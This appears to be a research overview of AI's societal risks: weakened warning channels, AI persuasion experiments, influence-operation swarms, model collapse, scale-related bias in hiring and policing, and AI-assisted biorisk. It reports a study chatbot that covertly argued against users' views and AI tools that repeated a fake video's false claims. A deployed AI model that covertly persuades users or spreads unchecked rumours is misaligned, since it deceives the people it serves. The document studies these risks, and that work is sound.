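Missed alarms are harder to document, because a warning that nobody reads leaves little trace. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that public bodies have relied on the time it takes to write a complaint or an appeal to keep the number within what staff can read. Language models remove that limit, and an agency legally required to process every submission cannot ignore the surplus. After the 2020 US election, activists without advanced AI sent Maricopa County, Arizona, so many public records requests that it had to divert election staff to answer them. Agencies can use AI to sort submissions, but staff may then never see the warnings it sorts incorrectly.

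Warnings can also fail to pass between organisations. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. If an agency spots a foreign operation but can no longer reach the targeted state, the effect is much the same as if it had missed the operation. AI did not cause this gap, but it makes the gap more harmful by making such operations cheaper.

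### One conversation and eight weeks

People may also distrust a true warning because someone has already persuaded them of the opposite. The strongest evidence that AI is good at persuasion comes from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

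AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control conversation. Random members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. In the remaining experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm.

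AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the volume of information. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People who cannot tell true claims from false ones can protect themselves only by doubting both, which would include doubting true warnings.

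But the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation effect had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot platform, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the topic came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

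Eight weeks of covert argument shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from a single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points, while covert argument shifted them by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

One reason is that the argument rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But low exposure cannot be the whole explanation, since the estimated effect on people who did hear the argument was still only 0.068. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open ones.

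Timing also makes the contrast look larger than it is, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it ended. If that effect faded as much as the effects in the British experiments did, about 0.05 would remain some months later, not far above the covert result.

Mass influence therefore depends on the strength of the effect in one conversation, the share of people who have such a conversation, and the share of the effect that lasts. If 5% of voters (an illustrative figure) had a conversation like those in the British experiments, average opinion would move by about 0.6 points on the 100-point scale at first, and by 0.1 points some months later. An opposing campaign could cancel the remaining shift.

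The fading of persuasive effects offers less protection in an emergency, because a false belief that the tap water is safe can harm people the same day, whereas a campaign against a policy needs its effect to last until people vote. Neither study tested beliefs of this kind, so how easily AI could change them is still unknown.

Covert persuasion may also lower people's opinion of the source more than it changes their views on the issue. Participants who used the covert chatbot rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, and were less willing to keep using it. These shifts were more than three times the shift in their views on basic income. Their stated trust in the platform hardly changed, though, so it is unclear whether they would have doubted a true warning from it.

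### Swarms of fake people

People running a campaign could use fake personas to raise a subject if they cannot wait for users to raise it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

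People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a swarm of thousands of AI-run accounts that look independent could make an opinion appear to have majority support. Existing detectors look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, and a swarm could avoid them by giving each account its own style and schedule. Swarms could also harass journalists, academics and whistleblowers until they withdraw from public life, which would silence some of the people most likely to raise an alarm.

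The historical comparison is Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, which people ran mostly by hand. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as a sign that human operators are expensive and slow, a limit that AI could remove. But such content may mostly reach a small group of users no matter how much of it there is, a less alarming explanation that also fits the figures. The article presents the harms it describes as conditional on how platforms, media and governments respond.

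Actual use is well short of the full definition. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of automation:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary political messages.
2. People direct a network of fake personas that post coordinated content.
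3. AI agents adjust messages and targets to the reactions they get, with less supervision.
4. AI agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide the work among themselves.

They expect teams of people and AI to be the most immediate danger, because people supply local knowledge, judgement and credible accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operations that used its model Claude, and most of them look like level 1 or 2. One was a commercial platform with about a thousand fake X accounts, a fake news site and voter data for all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic found no evidence that the platform's content had spread into real communities. Another operation ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 accounts. Investigators noticed signs of coordination when the sites published almost identical articles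 within three minutes, the kind of mistake a true swarm would avoid.

The operations that could most reliably reach an audience used older channels. Four people used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media, which already had viewers and readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) likewise reports that people who misuse its models typically combine them with ordinary websites and social media accounts. These reports cover only operations that the companies caught, so they may miss the most skilful ones. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, October 2026) reported that officials feared the same tactics in the midterms, but that it was unclear whether anyone was using them there.

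### Model collapse

AI can also damage the information that people and later AI systems rely on. Training models on text written by earlier models can cause *model collapse*, a loss of quality and variety in which rare information disappears first. Suppose that one document in a set of 1,000 mentions an unusual side effect of a drug, and that a model trained on the set writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them mentions it is 37%. If none does, and a new model learns only from those documents, the information is lost for good, even though no model was biased against it. If it survives, it faces a similar risk in the next generation. Real models may lose it sooner, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that models' output often varies less than their training data.

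Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original human text in each generation's training data, the decline was minor.

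Later work showed that the harm depends heavily on whether new text replaces the old or is added to it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation adds some error. If each generation's data replaces the last, the total error grows without limit. If developers keep all the earlier data, including the human data, the total stays below about 1.64 times the initial error (the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). In experiments with language models, keeping the old data also prevented collapse. However, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

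The 2024 experiment by Shumailov and colleagues is a poor forecast for leading models because developers usually keep their human-written training text. Leading models have kept improving as AI-written text has spread. But general improvement could hide the loss of rare facts, and early signs of an unfamiliar danger are often rare facts.

Adding human-written text to training data does not protect against deliberate contamination, since humans can write propaganda too. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit and so appears to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect training data. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and showed that further training on such material made open models more favourable to China's institutions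 and leaders.

### Are the fears exaggerated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They wrote that more misinformation need not mean people see more of it, because there is already far more than anyone reads, and a small group with a strong appetite for it consumes most of it. Better fakes add little when crude ones already work. Personalised messages have shown limited advantages and still have to reach the people they target.

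The evidence from 2026 supports them on reach. The Malaysian network had a thousand accounts but no sign of a real following, and Velez and colleagues could not get their argument to 40% of participants even though they controlled the whole platform. People also rarely bring up politics with chatbots on their own. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

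The 2023 argument about quality has held up less well. AI now out-persuades professional canvassers and champion debaters, and Simon's own September 2026 article is titled *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. The Lancaster picture, however, fits the claim that crude fakes are enough. A publishing executive who examined it pointed to unnatural lighting and a missing fence, but it still stopped the trains.

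Chatbots can also spread misinformation in a way that the 2023 argument does not address. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. Someone who asks such a tool whether a rumour is true is trying to check it, not looking for misinformation. The episode shows how a check can fail when it draws on the same source as the rumour, though it does not show that any votes changed.

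The larger gap in the case against alarm is that it concerns people who choose what to read. A voter can ignore a fake picture of a bridge, but a rail controller or an agency with a duty to process what it receives cannot. The picture only needed to worry one control room, so small effects on public opinion are weak evidence that warning channels are safe. Assessing those channels requires knowing how many false alarms arrive and how many of them staff can check, but the evidence so far is mostly single incidents like the one in Lancaster.

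## What happens to bias as AI systems scale

Bias is a more persistent problem than a one-time failure because a biased system errs in the same direction every time it runs. Scale-related bias is systematic error that changes as AI systems grow. Growth can mean that developers train larger models on more data, that one system takes over decisions many people used to make, or that a system's outputs become data for its later decisions. Bias can fall with one kind of growth and rise with another. For example, a new model might treat each applicant more fairly than the recruiters it replaces, yet leave some applicants with nowhere else to apply because every employer uses it.

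### Larger models and more data

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writers, without mentioning race. The texts included 2,019 tweets paired with translations into the other dialect that kept the same meaning. In a hypothetical trial where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard American English. When asked to sentence a murderer to life or death, they chose death in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard American English.

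Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more of this hidden prejudice. They showed less prejudice when the questions named African Americans openly. Training on human ratings also reduced open prejudice without clearly changing the hidden prejudice. A developer who tested only for open prejudice would have thought the problem was shrinking. The trend with size is based on few models, though. The largest size class seems to have contained only one, and all 12 models tested are now old.

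Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, compared versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with captions, trained on either 400 million or 2 billion captioned images from the web. The models were given portraits of 597 people, all in the same grey T-shirt, and had to match each portrait with one of eight labels, including "human being", "animal" and "criminal". The table shows the share of men whom three of the model designs labelled "criminal".

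| | Black men, 400 million images | Black men, 2 billion | White men, 400 million | White men, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | 89% | 49% | 63% | 27% |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | 99% | 80% | 89% | 33% |
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | 12% | 77% | 8% | 61% |

Training on more data made the larger model far more likely to label men as criminals and the smaller ones less likely. But a lower rate does not always mean less bias. In ViT-B-32, one of the smaller models, the rate fell much further for White men than for Black men, so the gap between them grew from 10 percentage points to 46. Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or wording could reverse the results. The larger dataset's curators also let captions match their pictures less closely, so lower data quality may explain part of the effect.

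### Tests of current models

Recent tests do not show a consistent relationship between model size and bias. *AesBiasBench* (2025) examines how models judge the appeal of images for users of different gender, age and education. In the InternVL2.5 family, bias fell steadily as models grew from 1 billion to 38 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But in a later generation, InternVL3.5, the 38-billion version had the largest bias gap of all 23 models in *Melange* (2026), about four times that of a 30-billion version. The two papers used different tests, so the change between generations may be smaller than these results suggest. *Melange* attributes bias mainly to how each family processes images and to its alignment training, because the pattern across categories of bias hardly changes with size.

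Measured bias also depends on how researchers test for it. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) measured the correlation between model size and gender, race and religious bias on five benchmarks. When models compared groups directly, larger models had larger gaps in all 15 combinations of benchmark and bias type, and the correlation was statistically significant in nine. When models judged each group separately, the correlation was significant in only one combination, and larger models had smaller gaps in five. A model can also seem fair because it declines to answer, so *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) includes a test that forces models to choose.

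The effect of a model's size is easy to confuse with the effects of its age and training. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* also gives results for four generations of Qwen models with between 27 and 35 billion parameters. When the models were told to answer at random, their gaps on the RedditBias benchmark were, from oldest to newest, 45%, 19%, 12% and 3%. Since the models were about the same size, something other than size must have caused most of that fall.

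Direct comparison matters for hiring, where the task is often to rank people. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by having them rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated African American English less favourably when each tweet was presented alone. The gap usually grew when both versions were presented together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Some other versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase. Naming the dialect often widened the gap further, so open prejudice also remains. After Llama-3.1-8B was retrained to rate both versions alike, the side-by-side gap narrowed for four traits but widened for eight.

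More training data may not reduce bias if it has the same mix of dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it. The models that score answers during training also tend to give lower scores to answers in African American English. However, the effect of dialect depends on what a model is asked. In a small test with 15 pairs of sentences, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found that dialect made almost no difference to whether three models expected a writer to get into trouble. But Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2 still tended to infer a poorer and less educated background from African American English.

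Harmful stereotypes can persist even when several models are used, and testing only in English can miss some of them. *StereoTales* (2026) found that all 23 models it tested, whatever their size, produced harmful stereotypes in open-ended writing. The same stereotypes recurred across companies' models but varied among the ten languages tested. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) found that three proprietary models made less lopsided choices between groups than three open-weight models in English, Spanish, French and German. However, lopsided choices do not prove that a model endorses a stereotype.

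### One model for ten employers

Suppose that 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and that each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers make mistakes independently, an applicant's chance of being wrongly rejected by all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million, so this probably happens to nobody. If the employers all use one model that gives an applicant the same answer every time, it happens to 20,000 people. Both cases produce 200,000 wrongful rejections, but independent mistakes affect 89% of applicants, while the shared model's mistakes all fall on the same 20%.

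This can happen even if employers don't share a whole model. If a shared flaw causes a tenth of each employer's mistakes, it leads every employer to wrongly reject the same 2% or so of applicants, about 2,000 people.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026) looked for this pattern in about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning and willingness to take risks, and a model used the results to decide whether to recommend them for the position. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. If decisions were independent and every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 1 in 6,000. More people received no recommendation than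 independence would predict even when the calculation used each position's own rejection rate.

Only 42 models served more than one company, but even separate models used the same game results. The vendor reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect applications for most of a year.

In a simulation that ran 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But real people apply to far fewer positions. When Bommasani and colleagues restricted the choice to positions that similar applicants had tried, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. It would have taken 10 if the decisions were independent.

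Independent employers may also reject the same people if those people lack the necessary skills, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if the companies decided independently. But its designers made the résumés equally appealing, which removed the main reason for independent employers to agree. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the 4% comes from sharing a vendor.

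Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that uniform decisions need not leave more people without work. If several firms hire in turn from the same ranking, each takes the best remaining candidate until all the jobs are full. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people miss out as when each firm has its own ranking, although they may be different people. Separate algorithms can also leave someone jobless even if all of them rank that person second, because each firm may hire a different first choice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which shared hiring advice also seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare.

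This is a good argument about the total number of people without jobs, but it does not cover decisions where the number of places is not fixed. If every bank uses the same model to block suspicious accounts, wrongly blocking one customer does not free up an account for someone else, so making the same errors at every bank can increase the number of people who cannot get an account anywhere. Even when the number of jobs is fixed, a wrongly rejected applicant gains nothing by applying to another employer whose model gives the same score and who has enough higher-ranked candidates.

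### When decisions return as data

A hiring model gets evidence about an applicant's work only if someone hires that person, and a policing model gets much of its evidence from places where police already go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime in area A or area B, and its colour shows the area. Every day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the only officer goes to the area it represents. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour is added.

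If both areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols eventually settles at a level that depends on chance. If the urn starts with one ball for each area, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 100 for each, the final split will usually give each area between 43% and 57% of patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that if 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B uncover a crime, all patrols will eventually go to B, although B has only 52% of the crime.

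This shift can take a very long time. If the two areas start with equally long records, B's record has to grow about 30-billion-fold before B gets 90% of patrols. The shift is much faster if old records are gradually removed. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the system moved towards sending every patrol to the area with more drug crime, although the correct share was 57%.

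Residents' crime reports can weaken the loop because they do not depend on where officers go. In the 10% and 11% example, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%, if reports count as much as officers' discoveries and both reflect the true rates. The error is larger if crime rates differ more or discoveries are given more weight.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system should ignore 90% of the crimes that officers discover there. This worked in the urn model and in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program. The runaway loop has been proven in a mathematical model and reproduced in simulations, but neither shows how strong it is in a real city. Both also assume that police find crime at its true rate and that residents report it accurately. If these assumptions are wrong, the correction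 may fail too.

### The butterfly effect

*The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrara, 2023) argues that small flaws in data or design can grow into large, unpredictable unfairness. The name comes from the idea in chaos theory that a butterfly's wingbeat could lead to a distant tornado. Ferrara lists several ways small flaws could grow, including unbalanced training data, feedback loops, biases that compound across components, and deliberate attacks.

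The examples come from other researchers' work. In one, a healthcare algorithm used medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, so it gave Black patients lower risk scores than White patients with similar conditions. In another, a recruiting tool favoured men after training on ten years of mostly male résumés. Both harms came from large, identifiable mistakes that would probably cause much the same harm each time.

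In a chaotic system, by contrast, small differences keep growing. To test for chaos, researchers could train the same system many times with tiny changes and see whether its biases diverged. Ferrara's examples include no such test, so the butterfly effect remains an analogy for most of them. The urn with equal crime rates comes closer to chaos, because a few chance discoveries in the first days can permanently change the split of patrols. Even so, the urn is not chaotic, because each new ball has less effect as the record grows.

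### How people learn a model's bias

People can also be part of the loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked participants whether sets of 12 faces were more sad or more happy on average. The first participants answered "more sad" about 53% of the time, though the correct rate was 50%. A model trained on their answers classified the faces as more sad about 65% of the time. When new participants saw the model's judgements, their rate of "more sad" answers rose from about 50% to about 56%.

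Measured from the correct 50%, the bias was 3 points in the first group, 15 in the model and 6 in the second group. The loop gain from the first group to the second was therefore about 2, measured over a single round. The experiment shows that a model can amplify people's bias and pass it on to others, but it is an extrapolation to say that the bias would keep growing over many rounds. Seeing other people's answers did not have the same effect. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate model improved people's judgements, so models can spread corrections as well as bias.

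Models may also favour people who use models. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. GPT-4 chose the product with the AI-written description nearly nine times out of ten, while human raters chose it just over a third of the time. The study had few human raters, and the models it tested are now old. For papers and films, the raters also leaned towards the AI-written text, so better writing may explain part of the models' preference.

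If employers' screening models prefer AI-written applications, qualified applicants who write their own will lose places to others who use AI. More applicants will then use it, and those selected will increasingly be people whose applications suit the model. A later model trained on successful applications could learn the same preference, even if using AI to write an application is unrelated to how well someone works.

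### From uniform errors to weaker appeals

These effects could combine to make mistakes harder to correct. When employers decide independently, a company can discover its mistake if a rejected applicant succeeds elsewhere. If every employer uses the same model, they may all reject that applicant, and the evidence would never appear. The model's record may look excellent because it covers only the people the model recommended. Recruiters who mostly see recommended applicants also get less practice at judging other applicants, and may come to share the model's bias.

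An appeal provides a fresh judgement only if the reviewer is independent. In the example with ten employers, the shared model shut out 20,000 qualified people. If all of them appeal once and an independent reviewer corrects 70% of the mistakes, 6,000 people remain shut out. If the reviewer has learned to trust the model and corrects only 10%, 18,000 remain. A second AI model may not be a much better reviewer, since different models often make the same errors.

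There is some evidence for the separate links in this chain, but nobody has shown the whole chain occurring. Bommasani and colleagues do not know how employers used the recommendations, and the experiment with faces did not involve recruiters. Employers can also stop using a vendor. Even the whole chain would fall well short of loss of human control as long as employers still have records that do not come from the model and people who can judge applicants. It would come closer if many institutions lost both.

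### When one system is easier to correct

Bias can also be easier to remove when employers share a system. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when one algorithm's ranking determines the outcomes, investigators can trace discrimination to it more easily than to the interaction of many algorithms. The vendor can then correct the model for every employer at once, whereas separate biased procedures would each need their own correction.

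This advantage depends on the audit being detailed enough. Across all of pymetrics's positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and US guidelines call for closer scrutiny when it falls below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about 26% of the applications from Black applicants. Official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to let auditors pool data from several employers, which could hide the same problem.

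Auditors also need access, which pymetrics gave voluntarily but other vendors may refuse. The correction has to work, too. Kondapally and colleagues' retraining widened more side-by-side gaps than it narrowed, and a vendor that installed such a correction everywhere would spread the new errors just as quickly.

Finding wrongful rejections requires evidence about the people the model turned down. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher Kathleen Creel's proposal that each firm add some randomness to its screening. In the example above, suppose each of the ten employers interviews a random 10% of the applicants the shared model rejects. A qualified person whom the model rejects everywhere then has a 65% chance of at least one interview. The number of qualified people with no interview falls from 20,000 to about 7,000, and the employers get evidence about the model's mistakes from applicants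 chosen at random rather than by the model.

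## How AI changes the risks of biotechnology

A single successful misuse of biotechnology could cause a disaster, because an organism that spreads from person to person keeps multiplying after its release. A biased hiring model, by contrast, does harm through many small errors. Whether AI makes a biological disaster more likely depends on which tools people use, what they can already do and what obstacles they face.

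### Assistants, design tools and accidents

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can explain a biology paper, help plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. Biological design tools are specialised models that learn from data such as protein sequences and propose new ones. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) describes a fluorescent protein generated entirely by such a tool. Its sequence was very different from those of natural proteins, but it still glowed when scientists made it. Assistants could give more people the abilities that experts already have, whereas design tools could let experts do things that were previously impossible. This distinction is blurring because an assistant that can run software can also run a design tool.

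Biotechnology can cause harm deliberately or by accident. Even highly skilled people may cause accidents, such as a leak from a laboratory. AI might cause more accidents by helping more people do risky experiments, or prevent some by spotting mistakes.

Harmless and dangerous research can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying snake venom. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the chats voluntarily, and Gounder points out that there are no legal guardrails against such use.

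### From intent to outbreak

A deliberate outbreak requires someone with the intent, knowledge, practical skill and materials to cause one. The release then has to work, and the public-health response has to fail to contain it. AI might help attackers or defenders at most of these steps.

| Link | How AI might help an attacker | How AI might help defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Encouraging a user who is already considering harm | Flagging worrying requests to the developer |
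| Knowledge | Finding and explaining published science | Speeding up research on vaccines and treatments |
| Practical skill | Suggesting why an experiment failed | Training staff to work safely |
| Materials | Designing products that suppliers' checks do not recognise | Improving those checks |
| Release | Helping with planning | Spotting lapses that could lead to an accidental leak |
| Public-health response | Flooding health agencies with false reports | Detecting outbreaks earlier |

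Doubling the chance of success at one step doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds if nothing else changes, but different steps hold back different attackers. Someone without training may be unable to carry out even excellent instructions. A state weapons programme already has trained staff and laboratories, so basic advice adds little, though a design tool might add more. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, but not an absolute one.

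### A forecast for 2028

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025), the largest study of expert opinion on this risk, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance. The table gives the experts' median answers, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, and converts them to ten-year risks with the formula 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

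| Scenario | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

With safeguards, the risk falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. The 1.5% figure belongs to a different scenario and is not the starting point for this reduction. The safeguards were measures to stop people tricking AI models into ignoring their safety rules, and a law requiring companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. The first safeguard also depended on developers keeping the most capable models proprietary, since anyone who can download a model can try to remove its protections.

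The ten-year figures assume that the risk is the same every year. This is a strong assumption, because the experts forecast the risk only for 2028, and both AI and the safeguards will change. If the risk started at 0.3% and doubled every two years (an illustrative rate), the ten-year risk would be about 17%, higher than any figure in the table. A near miss could lower the risk by prompting governments to add controls.

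The formula also treats the years as independent, although an error in the estimate would affect all of them. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the true annual risk is 15% and a nine-in-ten chance that it is almost zero, which averages to about 1.5%. The ten-year risk is then about 8% instead of 14%.

Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the written test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This does not mean that the annual risk is now 1.5%, because the experts may have assumed that an AI system that did this well on the test would be equally useful in a laboratory, which the test result does not show.

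GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a similar increase using historical cases, expert judgement and a simple model. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a fairly complex virus by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The eleven reviewers gave similar median estimates, but with great uncertainty.

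### Written tests and laboratory trials

The written test in the forecast was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks specialised questions about why experiments go wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model in the original study answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists in their own areas of expertise. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the document that reports a developer's tests of a new model).

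AI also helps beginners with computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy for written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience for coding tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, none of which required laboratory experiments, participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval about 2.6 to 6.9).

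Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model the stages of making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters off, while the others had only the internet. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and were trained only in laboratory safety.

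Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. With so few successes, even ten in the AI group against five in the other would not have been statistically significant.

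Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

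The models often gave wrong details on the task that needed the most analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model. This fits the idea that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by watching and practising and find hard to put into words.

The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

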